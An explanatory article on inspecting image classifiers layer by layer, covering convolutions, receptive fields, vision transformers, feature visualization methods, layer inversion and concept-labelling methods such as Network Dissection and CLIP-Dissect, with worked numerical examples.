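# What layer-by-layer inspection of an image classifier reveals, and what it misses

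## What does it mean to inspect an image classifier layer by layer?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through a long series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the numbers in the layer before it. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but they don't choose the weights, which determine what each layer computes. Training sets the weights by automatically adjusting them over many labelled pictures until the scores mostly agree with the labels. A finished network therefore comes with no explanation of what its parts do.

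To inspect an image classifier layer by layer, researchers take a trained network and describe the patterns in a picture that make each layer's components respond. They have done this for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) say in a Stanford lecture, *Image Classification with CNNs*, that convolutional networks were dominant from about 2012 to 2020 and that vision transformers took over in 2021. Much of the best-known inspection work is on convolutional networks.

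### One photograph in a convolutional network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced the image classifier GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Later researchers have often inspected it under its other name, InceptionV1. The team built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The classes are so narrow that "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" are different answers. A photograph of a Siberian husky enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all.

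The first operation is a convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network places it over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that lies over it, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. The sum is one number of the output. Then the filter moves along and the calculation repeats. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this through with a filter of only two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. Let white pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0, and take one row of a picture that shows a black block on a white ground:

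```
pixels:   1   1   0   0   0   0   1   1
output:     0   1   0   0   0  -1   0
```

The first output is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, because the two pixels are equal. The second is 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1, where white changes to black. The output is 0 over the black pixels, and 0×1 + 1×(−1) = −1 where black changes back to white. If every row of the picture is the same, the output has a vertical stripe of 1s at one side of the block and a vertical stripe of −1s at the other. Turning the picture on its side makes the output 0 everywhere, because the filter detects only vertical edges.

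The filters in a real classifier are learned in training, not designed by hand. The textbook starts the same two-weight filter from random values, trains it for ten rounds on the picture and the desired output, and ends with weights of about 1.04 and −0.93. Filters in working networks are larger and span all the colours at once, so a filter of 5 by 5 pixels over three colours has 75 weights and a bias.

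Each filter slides over the whole picture and produces its own grid of outputs, called a channel or feature map. GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time and produce 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers. A filter in the next convolution takes all 64 channels as input, so it can combine, for example, a vertical edge in one channel with a horizontal edge in another.

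A step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. In the example above, the −1 becomes zero, and the channel now marks only edges that run from white to black. The network needs this step to benefit from having many layers, because convolutions are sums of products, and a stack of them with nothing in between would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

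Pooling then shrinks the grids. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window. Li and colleagues give the example of a grid with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4, which two-by-two windows reduce to the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Max pooling discards the exact position of each maximum, so a small shift of the dog in the frame changes the result little.

Filters and pooling windows together determine the receptive field of a unit, the region of the picture that can affect its output at one position. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, point out that two stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels, and three such layers cover 7 by 7. Steps larger than one pixel speed up the growth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general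 formula. If k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on are the widths of the successive windows and s₁, s₂, s₃ the steps by which they move, the width of the receptive field is

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

The table applies this formula to GoogLeNet, using the grid sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", numbered 3a to 5b. Each module runs filters of widths 1, 3 and 5 in parallel with a pooling step, then stacks the resulting channels. The receptive fields are calculated from the widest filter in each module.

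| Stage | Grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224×224 | 3 | 1 |
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| Module 3a | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| Module 3b | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| Module 4b | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| Module 5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 |

A unit in the first convolution cannot detect a dog's ear in a close portrait because it receives input from only 7 by 7 pixels. From module 4b on, the receptive field is wider than the photograph, so its size alone rules out very little that a unit could detect. These sizes are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective field, which weights each pixel by its influence on the unit, is bell-shaped and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Araujo and colleagues explain that this happens because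 a pixel near the centre reaches the unit by more paths than a pixel at the edge.

GoogLeNet then averages each of the 1,024 grids from module 5b into a single number. Each class score is a weighted sum of these 1,024 averages. A last step called softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the husky class scores 8, the Eskimo dog class 7, and every other class far less. The probabilities are then about 73% and 27%. If the Eskimo dog's score fell to 5, the husky's probability would rise to about 95%, even though the husky's score hadn't changed. Researchers who measure how much a component contributes to an answer therefore have to say whether they mean the score or the probability.

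### How a vision transformer differs

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which has no sliding filters after its first step. The network cuts the picture into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. It converts each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the "Base" model, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector at the front, the class token (CLS token), which corresponds to no part of the picture. The final classifier computes the label from this vector alone, so information from the patches can affect the label only if it reaches the class token first.

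Two kinds of block alternate through the model's 12 layers. An attention block moves information between positions. Each of its 12 attention heads computes three short vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network) works on each position separately. It expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smoothed version of ReLU, and compresses them back to 768.

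Each block adds its output to the vector that it received:

after attention: z′ = z + attention(z)

after the MLP: z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Both blocks first normalise their input. The vector at each position is a running total of the starting vector and every contribution since, which researchers call the residual stream. This makes "layer" a less clear-cut notion than in GoogLeNet, because every later block receives a sum that still includes what earlier blocks added.

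Depth also no longer limits the size of the pattern a layer can detect, because the first attention block already connects every patch with every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information and found that some heads in the lowest layers cover most of the image, while others stay local. The distances grow with depth, but this growth results from training, whereas in a convolutional network the design imposes it.

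### Units, activations, features and ablation

Writers on inspection use the word "unit" loosely. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* applies it to a single neuron, a channel, a whole layer and even a class probability. Here it means one component whose response researchers study, usually a channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron. In *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a neuron belongs to one channel at one position in the grid, and a channel includes the neurons at every position. Module 3b of GoogLeNet has 480 channels and 784 positions, so it has 376,320 neurons. Most work on convolutional networks describes channels because the 784 neurons in a channel share the same weights, so one description can cover them all. GoogLeNet's nine modules still have 5,488 channels in total. In a vision transformer, the nearest equivalent of a channel is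 a neuron in an MLP block, which produces one value per patch, forming a 14-by-14 map.

The activation of a unit is the number it outputs for a given input. A channel outputs a grid of activations, which researchers usually average when they want a single number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Chris Olah, in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives cars, curves, edges and floppy ears as examples of what a neuron might detect. Features need not correspond one to one with units, which are parts of the network. *Zoom In*, an essay from Olah's group, identifies features with directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. For example, if 0.8 times the activation of one channel plus 0.6 times that of another tracks floppy ears better than either channel alone, the floppy-ear feature corresponds to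 that combination.

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activation to see how the output changes. Near the end of GoogLeNet, the effect can be calculated directly. If one of the 1,024 averages is 2.0 for the husky photograph and its weight for the husky class is 1.5, the channel contributes 3.0 to the score, and setting the average to zero lowers the score by 3.0. A change to a channel in module 3b passes through seven more modules, each with its own ReLU steps, so the only way to learn its effect is to run the network. The effect also depends on the replacement value. Zero may be very unusual for a unit that is normally active, so some researchers insert the unit's average over many pictures instead.

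### What inspection claims to deliver

Inspecting an image classifier layer by layer produces a list of the units or directions in each layer and the pattern each responds to. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is of little use even to experts, whereas anyone can understand that the floppy ear detector fired. With such a list, one could run the husky photograph through the network and see which patterns each layer detected, from edges near the input to animal parts in later layers.

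That is a claim about what makes each unit respond, not about what the later layers do with the response. Molnar considers the method valuable but warns that it can give an illusion of understanding, because the channels interact in complex ways and someone can know that a certain neuron in layer 7 responds to daisies without knowing how the network works.

In the philosophy of science, *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) distinguishes local methods, global methods and holistic explanations. Local methods explain one output, for instance by marking the regions of the photograph that raised the husky score. Global methods provide information about the whole model. A holistic explanation, Kästner and Crook's own term, captures the entire functional structure of a trained network, meaning how all its relevant parts work together to produce its behaviour.

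A global method does not necessarily give a holistic explanation. Kästner and Crook's example is the partial dependence plot, a graph of how a model's output changes on average as one input property varies. The plot describes the whole model, and textbooks class it as global, but it shows almost nothing about how the model works inside. Kästner and Crook grant that an ideal global method could produce a holistic explanation, but judge that no existing one comes close. A complete list of patterns for every layer would be global in the same sense, because it would cover the full depth of the network and would not depend on any single photograph. Whether it would also be holistic depends on how much of the network's functional structure one can recover from a list of its parts.

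Training produces the structure in question. Szegedy and colleagues chose every size in the table above before training began. Anyone can look up those sizes and the trained weights, but looking them up doesn't explain how the network distinguishes a husky from an Eskimo dog.

### Three tests of understanding

Kästner and Crook argue that a good account of a network's organisation should let people predict and control its behaviour. They also discuss a case in which researchers went further and rebuilt part of a network by hand. Their discussion suggests testing any description of a classifier's insides by whether people can use it to predict the classifier's behaviour, control that behaviour, and rebuild part of the network.

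The first is to predict responses to new images. If a unit detects floppy ears, its activation should be high for a spaniel and low for a husky, whose ears stand up. Images are informative when rival descriptions of the unit imply different activations. Olah's group had found units in InceptionV1 that responded to curves, but the units might have been responding only to a limited set of curved objects. The group tested them on artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on fill or colour, which was evidence against the rival description.

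The second test is whether we can use the description to predict the effect of an intervention, such as which scores an ablation will raise or lower. A description can pass the first test and fail this one, because a unit may respond reliably to fur even though later layers hardly use its output. Removing the unit would then barely change the scores.

The third test, rebuilding the function from its description, requires the most detail. "This unit responds to curves" is enough to predict activations, but building the unit also requires knowing which earlier units feed into it, with what weights and in what arrangement. One member of Olah's group set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the structure the group had found in InceptionV1, and the two detectors responded very similarly to the same pictures. Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test in the philosopher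 Deborah Mayo's sense, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. The original curve detector spans five early layers and around 50,000 parameters, yet it only detects curves, a much simpler task than naming a breed.

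## How can one make a picture of what a unit responds to?

The simplest method is to run many thousands of real photographs through the trained network, record the chosen unit's activation for each, and keep the few with the highest values. For a channel, a researcher can crop each photograph to the receptive field of the position that responded most. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows nine such crops per channel for an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet.

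The crops are ordinary images, but it is often hard to tell which part of a crop the unit is responding to. The top crops for one of Zeiler and Fergus's channels seemed to have little in common because the objects in the foreground were all different, but the channel was responding to the grass behind them. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues had already raised this problem in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), and added that it is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them.

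A short list of top images can also hide part of what a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel whose top nine images suggested that it detected dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, but none of the nine images contained flowers. Sampling images from the whole range of activations makes such an omission less likely.

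### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus discovered the grass with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the classifier's operations in reverse. It works as follows:

1. Pass a photograph through the classifier, choose one activation, and set all the others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. The program records the position of each maximum (the "switches") on the way up and uses these positions to put the values back.
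3. Apply ReLU, so that the values stay positive as they were in the classifier.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch that produced it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer below until the values reach the pixels.

For step 2, take the earlier example of a four-by-four grid that max pooling reduced to the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Unpooling returns each number to its old place and fills the rest with zeros:

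```
pooled:   6 8      unpooled:   0 0 0 0
          3 4                  0 6 0 8
                               3 0 0 0
                               0 0 0 4
```

The output looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the channel's activity stand out. Zeiler and Fergus checked this reconstruction by sliding a grey square over the photograph. The channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction.

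Since the switches come from one photograph, a deconvnet explains a response to that photograph and cannot reveal a pattern that the dataset lacks. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method does not always work well in networks without max pooling, and proposes an alternative based on the gradient of the activation. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation changes when that number changes.

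### Building an image from nothing

Erhan and colleagues had used the gradient in 2009 to do without photographs altogether. Their method, activation maximisation, is the basis of what researchers now call feature visualization. It searches for

x* = the input x that maximises a(x), among all inputs of length ρ

where a(x) is the unit's activation and the length of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

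A unit with two inputs, a and b, might compute 3a + 4b. Without a limit on the input's length, there is no best input, because doubling both numbers doubles the activation. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and the best, (0.6, 0.8), gives 3×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 5. The maximum is 5 because the activation for these inputs equals 5 times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights (3, 4), and a cosine is at most 1.

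Gradient ascent finds this answer by small steps. Each step applies the update

x ← x + η × (gradient of a at x)

and then rescales x to the required length. The step size η is a number that the researcher sets. The gradient of this unit is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the first update gives (1.3, 0.4), which has length 1.36, and dividing by 1.36 gives (0.96, 0.29).

| Step | Input | Activation |
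|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |

Erhan and colleagues point out that for any unit in the first layer, the best input has the same proportions as the weights, so the ideal picture is the unit's filter. In deeper layers the gradient changes with the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step. It does this by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, but here the program changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

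Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled each result to the average vector length of the images in the dataset, and stopped when the activation barely rose. For most units, nine random starts led to roughly the same picture, which suggested that each unit had one preferred pattern. But these were small networks trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel image patches. With 20 by 20 patches, different starts no longer led to a single picture.

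Later researchers usually fix the number of steps in advance. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, while Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert observed that plain gradient ascent seems to keep improving, ever more slowly, for as long as it runs, so the stopping point is partly arbitrary.

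### Why the first results look like noise

On a full-size image, this procedure mostly produces fine speckle. The unit responds to it very strongly, but people can't recognise anything in it. One reason is the number of pixels. Yosinski and colleagues cite work that attributes such images to networks being locally linear, so the effects of many small changes roughly add up. Suppose that changing any one of the 150,528 numbers in GoogLeNet's input by 0.01 changes an activation by only 0.0001. Changing them all in the helpful direction then raises the activation by about 15, which may be more than a real floppy ear would. The same weakness makes possible adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

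The speckle is fine-grained partly because the gradient tends to alternate between large and small values, like a checkerboard. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once, and the gradient at each pixel adds up the contributions from every filter position that covers it. Max pooling adds to the effect by passing the gradient only to the position with the largest value in each window. Olah and his co-authors consider this an important part of the explanation, but say they don't fully understand the patterns.

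### Keeping the noise out

**Frequency penalties.** An image contains high frequencies where its brightness changes back and forth over a pixel or two. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) discourages them, where R measures how rough the image is and λ sets the penalty's strength. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0 0 0 9 9 9, which has one clean edge, has a total variation of 9, while the speckled row 0 9 0 9 0 9 has 45 and so gets a larger penalty.

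The exact formula for the penalty affects the picture. A sharp step from 0 to 9 and a gradual one through 3 and 6 both have a total variation of 9. If the differences are squared before they are added, the sharp step adds 81 to the penalty and the gradual one adds 27, so the penalty is lower for the blurred edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, found that the unsquared version left isolated spikes in their images, and that the squared version removed the spikes but washed out the edges. Yosinski and colleagues smoothed the image more directly by blurring it slightly every few steps, which removes real edges along with the noise.

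**Random transformations.** Before each step, the program shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly and at random. Speckle depends on exact alignment with the network's grids. For example, shifting a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, but a floppy ear looks much the same after such a shift. Over many steps, the image builds up only patterns that activate the unit despite these transformations. In *Feature Visualization*, each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

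Fourier parameterisation treats an image as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. The program adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, using a scale that makes coarse waves easier to change. Suppose that a unit of a coarse wave and a unit of a fine wave would raise the activation equally, and that the program controls each wave with a number. Adding 1 to the number adds 10 units of the coarse wave but only 1 of the fine wave. The gradient with respect to the coarse wave's number is then 10 times as large, so a plain gradient step changes that number 10 times as much and the coarse wave itself 100 times as much. Fine detail can still form, but only if the gradient consistently points towards it. Olah and his co-authors could not tell for sure whether this method only speeds up the search or also changes the image it ends with.

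Methods tuned on older networks worked less well on newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that Fourier-based pictures for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, which they did not see with VGG, an older convolutional network. Their method, MACO, writes each wave as r·e^(iφ), where the magnitude r is the wave's strength and the phase φ determines where its light and dark stripes fall. MACO sets every r to its average over real photographs and optimises only φ, so the program can rearrange the waves but cannot strengthen the fine ones. This also suits human vision, which relies more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects.

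Fel and colleagues tested the resulting class pictures on other classifiers. When the pictures were made from a network called ResNetV2, VGG16 assigned 90% of MACO's to the intended class, compared with 20% of those made with the older Fourier method. MACO also uses random crops and added noise. Removing both raised the class score from about 5 to nearly 12 but made the pictures look less like photographs.

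The same finding casts doubt on some comparisons between architectures. Zhu and Cangelosi applied one Fourier-based method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They found the transformer's pictures more abstract and diffuse, and attributed this to its use of attention. But if the Fourier method works worse on transformers, as Fel and colleagues found, the method may explain some of the difference.

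*VITAL* (2025) makes the picture's activations follow the same distribution as those of real images, instead of using simple image statistics. It reports better results than MACO.

The strongest way to make the pictures realistic is to use a learned prior, a second network trained on photographs that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The program then optimises the list, and every candidate looks like a photograph. However, it becomes unclear which parts of the picture reflect what the unit responds to and which come from the second network. If a unit responds only to floppy ears, the second network may still draw a whole spaniel, because the ears in its training photographs were attached to dogs. Fel and colleagues rejected learned priors for this reason.

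### Choosing what to maximise

The same network can yield very different pictures depending on the target:

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation at one position in a channel | One pattern, inside that neuron's receptive field |
| Channel | Activations of the channel at all positions | The pattern tends to repeat across the image |
| Layer | Sum of the squares of all activations in the layer | Exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to |
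| Class | Class score before softmax | Objects or parts typical of the class |

DeepDream is based on the layer target. The gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation itself, so the units that are already most active get the strongest push. For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximizing the score rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of other classes. In a vision transformer, Zhu and Cangelosi chose the same entry in each patch's vector and combined its values over all patches.

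The target can also be a direction that combines several units. When Olah and his co-authors added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the resulting picture was a black-and-white mosaic.

Reversing the sign produces the image that a unit responds to most negatively. For the unit that computes 3a + 4b, this is (−0.6, −0.8), with a value of −5. For the earlier two-weight edge filter, the positive picture has an edge running from white to black, and the negative picture has one running from black to white. The researcher has to use the value from before ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

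### When one picture is not enough

A single picture can suggest too narrow a description of what a unit responds to. One unit in GoogLeNet's module 4a produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, as if it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and his co-authors then optimised several images together, adding a diversity term that penalises similarity between them. The term compares which channels tend to be active in the same places in each image. Some of the new images had no eyes and some had upward curves, but all of them had the texture of fur. The idea that the unit responds to this texture was supported by photographs that activated it, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

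Because the diversity term pushes the images to differ, it can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or split a category in unnatural ways. In one case, the images for a ball unit showed several kinds of ball but did not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) varies the starting image instead. It uses a close copy of AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. The network's "grocery store" unit must respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront, and ordinary optimisation tends to mix fragments of the two. The method first collects the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and records the 4,096 activations that each produces in a late layer. It compresses these activations to two dimensions and groups the images into ten clusters. For each cluster, it averages the 15 images nearest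 the centre and starts gradient ascent from that blurry average.

The ten resulting pictures for "grocery store" included produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", they included a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Some of the grocery pictures scored higher as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store", which is reasonable for a picture of fruit on a shelf.

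The starting image influences the result but doesn't determine it. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a picture of a stuffed or sliced pepper, they got a whole one. For one hidden unit, pictures of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The researcher also sets the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures don't show that a unit has ten facets. Another hidden unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether it represented "something underwater" or several separate concepts, as a polysemantic unit does.

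One can also start from a real photograph to exaggerate whatever the unit responds to in it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this with InceptionV1. There, MACO gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast than the Fourier method, apparently because fixing the Fourier magnitudes restricted changes to the image too much.

### Reconstructing an image from a whole layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi used similar mathematics to find out how much of a photograph is still present in a given layer. They recorded all the activations Φ₀ that the photograph produced there, started again from random noise, and searched for an image x that minimises

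‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the squared difference between the new activations and the recorded ones, and R penalises unnatural images. The penalty is necessary because many inputs can produce the same activations. The unit that computes 3a + 4b outputs 5 for (0.6, 0.8), for (1, 0.5) and for (−1, 2). Someone who knows only that the output is 5 needs another rule to choose among these inputs, and choosing the shortest would select (0.6, 0.8).

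Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the later, fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements, and a single flamingo could become several of different sizes. The activations still matched closely, with an average error in the last layer of 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. The network's final scores are thus nearly the same for one flamingo as for several. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the activations still matched, but the images hardly looked natural.

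Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from their representations. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from the predicted class probabilities. A trained inverter can fill gaps with whatever is usual in photographs, so, as with a learned prior, some of the detail in the picture may not come from the representation.

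Inversion describes the information in a layer as a whole, but does not assign it to particular units. Later layers do not necessarily use the information that inversion recovers.

### From one best image to a distribution of images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation of a feature should describe a distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. They look for a new distribution q that is as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The solution is

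q(x) = p(x) · e^(β·s(x)) / Z

where β grows with the chosen level and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Images with high activations become more common, but none disappear. The table works this out for an invented floppy-ear feature and three kinds of image.

| Image | Activation | Natural share | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floppy ear | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
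| Ear partly hidden | 1 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Ear clearly visible | 2 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

A different rule keeps every image above a threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, all the images have clearly visible ears. Lowering it to 0.9 adds the images with partly hidden ears all at once, and they make up 90% of the collection. Zhou and colleagues identify both problems in searches for top-activating photographs, where the selection can change abruptly with the threshold and most of the images are only just above it.

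Gradient ascent with hand-made penalties faces two objections. First, maximising s(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to e^(s(x) − λR(x)), in which the penalty R takes the place of real knowledge about photographs. A total variation penalty, for example, assumes that images are made of smooth patches, so the picture reflects that assumption as well as the feature. Second, the most probable image can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but that sequence is so unlikely that it would never occur in practice.

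Zhou and colleagues draw images from q with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into a realistic image through many small steps. At each step, their program computes the feature's activation on the model's current estimate of the finished image, then adjusts the image slightly to raise that activation. Different initial noise gives different samples. Some earlier methods steered diffusion models with text prompts, which is difficult for the many features that are hard to put into words.

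They tested the method on the vision model DINOv3, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents a layer's activations with a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. For 100 randomly chosen features, raters looked at sets of four images and scored how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters gave the method's images an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO's, with the methods tuned to reach comparable activations. The ratings don't measure whether the raters could have predicted a feature's response to a new photograph.

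The objection to learned priors applies to diffusion models too. If a diffusion model draws a whole spaniel around the floppy ears, the rest of the dog may come from the model's training photographs. Comparing several samples helps, because a detail that changes between them is probably not essential to the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than gradient ascent and that favoring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. For example, realistic samples are unlikely to reveal that a classifier relies partly on fine speckle.

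## How can a unit or a layer be matched to a named concept?

Someone has to look at a feature visualization and decide what it shows. This is slow for GoogLeNet's 5,488 channels, and two people may describe the same picture differently. Researchers have therefore developed ways to calculate how well activations match named concepts, such as "grass", "wheel" or "striped". Some methods assign a name to each unit, while others start with a concept and test whether it can be detected from a layer's activations.

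*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The coactivation condition is that the part is active when the network receives instances of the concept. The functional role condition is that removing or manipulating the part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a floppy-ear unit should be active for photographs of spaniels, and removing it should make the network less able to use floppy ears to recognise a spaniel. If the coactivation condition is read literally, a unit that is always active would meet it for every concept, so a good measure also has to consider the unit's activity on images without the concept.

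### Comparing a unit's region with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the places where a unit is active with the places where people had marked a concept. Their dataset, Broden, merges five collections of labelled images and covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method works as follows:

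1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between neighbouring positions by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's region.
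5. Compare the region with the pixels that carry each label.

The score for step 5 is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the region and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The program adds up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing, leaving out images with no labels in the concept's category. If the highest-scoring concept has an IoU above 0.04, the unit is considered a detector for that concept.

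Suppose a unit's region covers 200 pixels, the label "dog" covers 600, and 80 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 200 + 600 − 80 = 720 pixels, so the score is 80/720, or about 0.11. The unit passes as a dog detector, although 60% of its region lies outside the dogs and it misses 520 of the 600 dog pixels. Even an overlap of 31 pixels would be enough, because 31/769 is just over the 0.04 threshold.

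Freiesleben objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain this low cut-off, and that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. The method itself partly explains the low scores, because the region contains only about 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers 5% of them can therefore score at most about 0.1, even if the whole region falls within it. A region placed at random would score no more than about 0.005. A score of 0.04 is therefore good evidence that the unit and the concept are associated, but poor evidence that the concept's name describes the unit. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared, so the comparisons between networks are more reliable than the label of any one unit.

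They also asked people to check the labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 highlighted image patches for each unit and decided whether the label described most of them. They accepted Network Dissection's label for 37% of units in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth, counting only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written description. A second group of raters accepted 82% of the human-written descriptions in the first layer and 91% in the fifth. Bau and colleagues say the first-layer result was poor because Broden lacks suitable colours and textures. The method cannot assign a concept that is missing from its dataset, and may assign a similar one instead. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

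Network Dissection tests only whether a unit is active where a concept appears in an image. It cannot show whether the network needs the unit to recognise dogs, which would require ablating the unit.

### Choosing a label with CLIP

Adding concepts to Broden takes a lot of work because people have to outline each one in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the two vectors similar when the text belongs to the image, so CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any picture.

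CLIP-Dissect takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. It uses CLIP to score every word against every image. It then runs the same images through the classifier, averages a unit's activation map for each image into one number, and chooses the word whose scores best match those numbers across the images.

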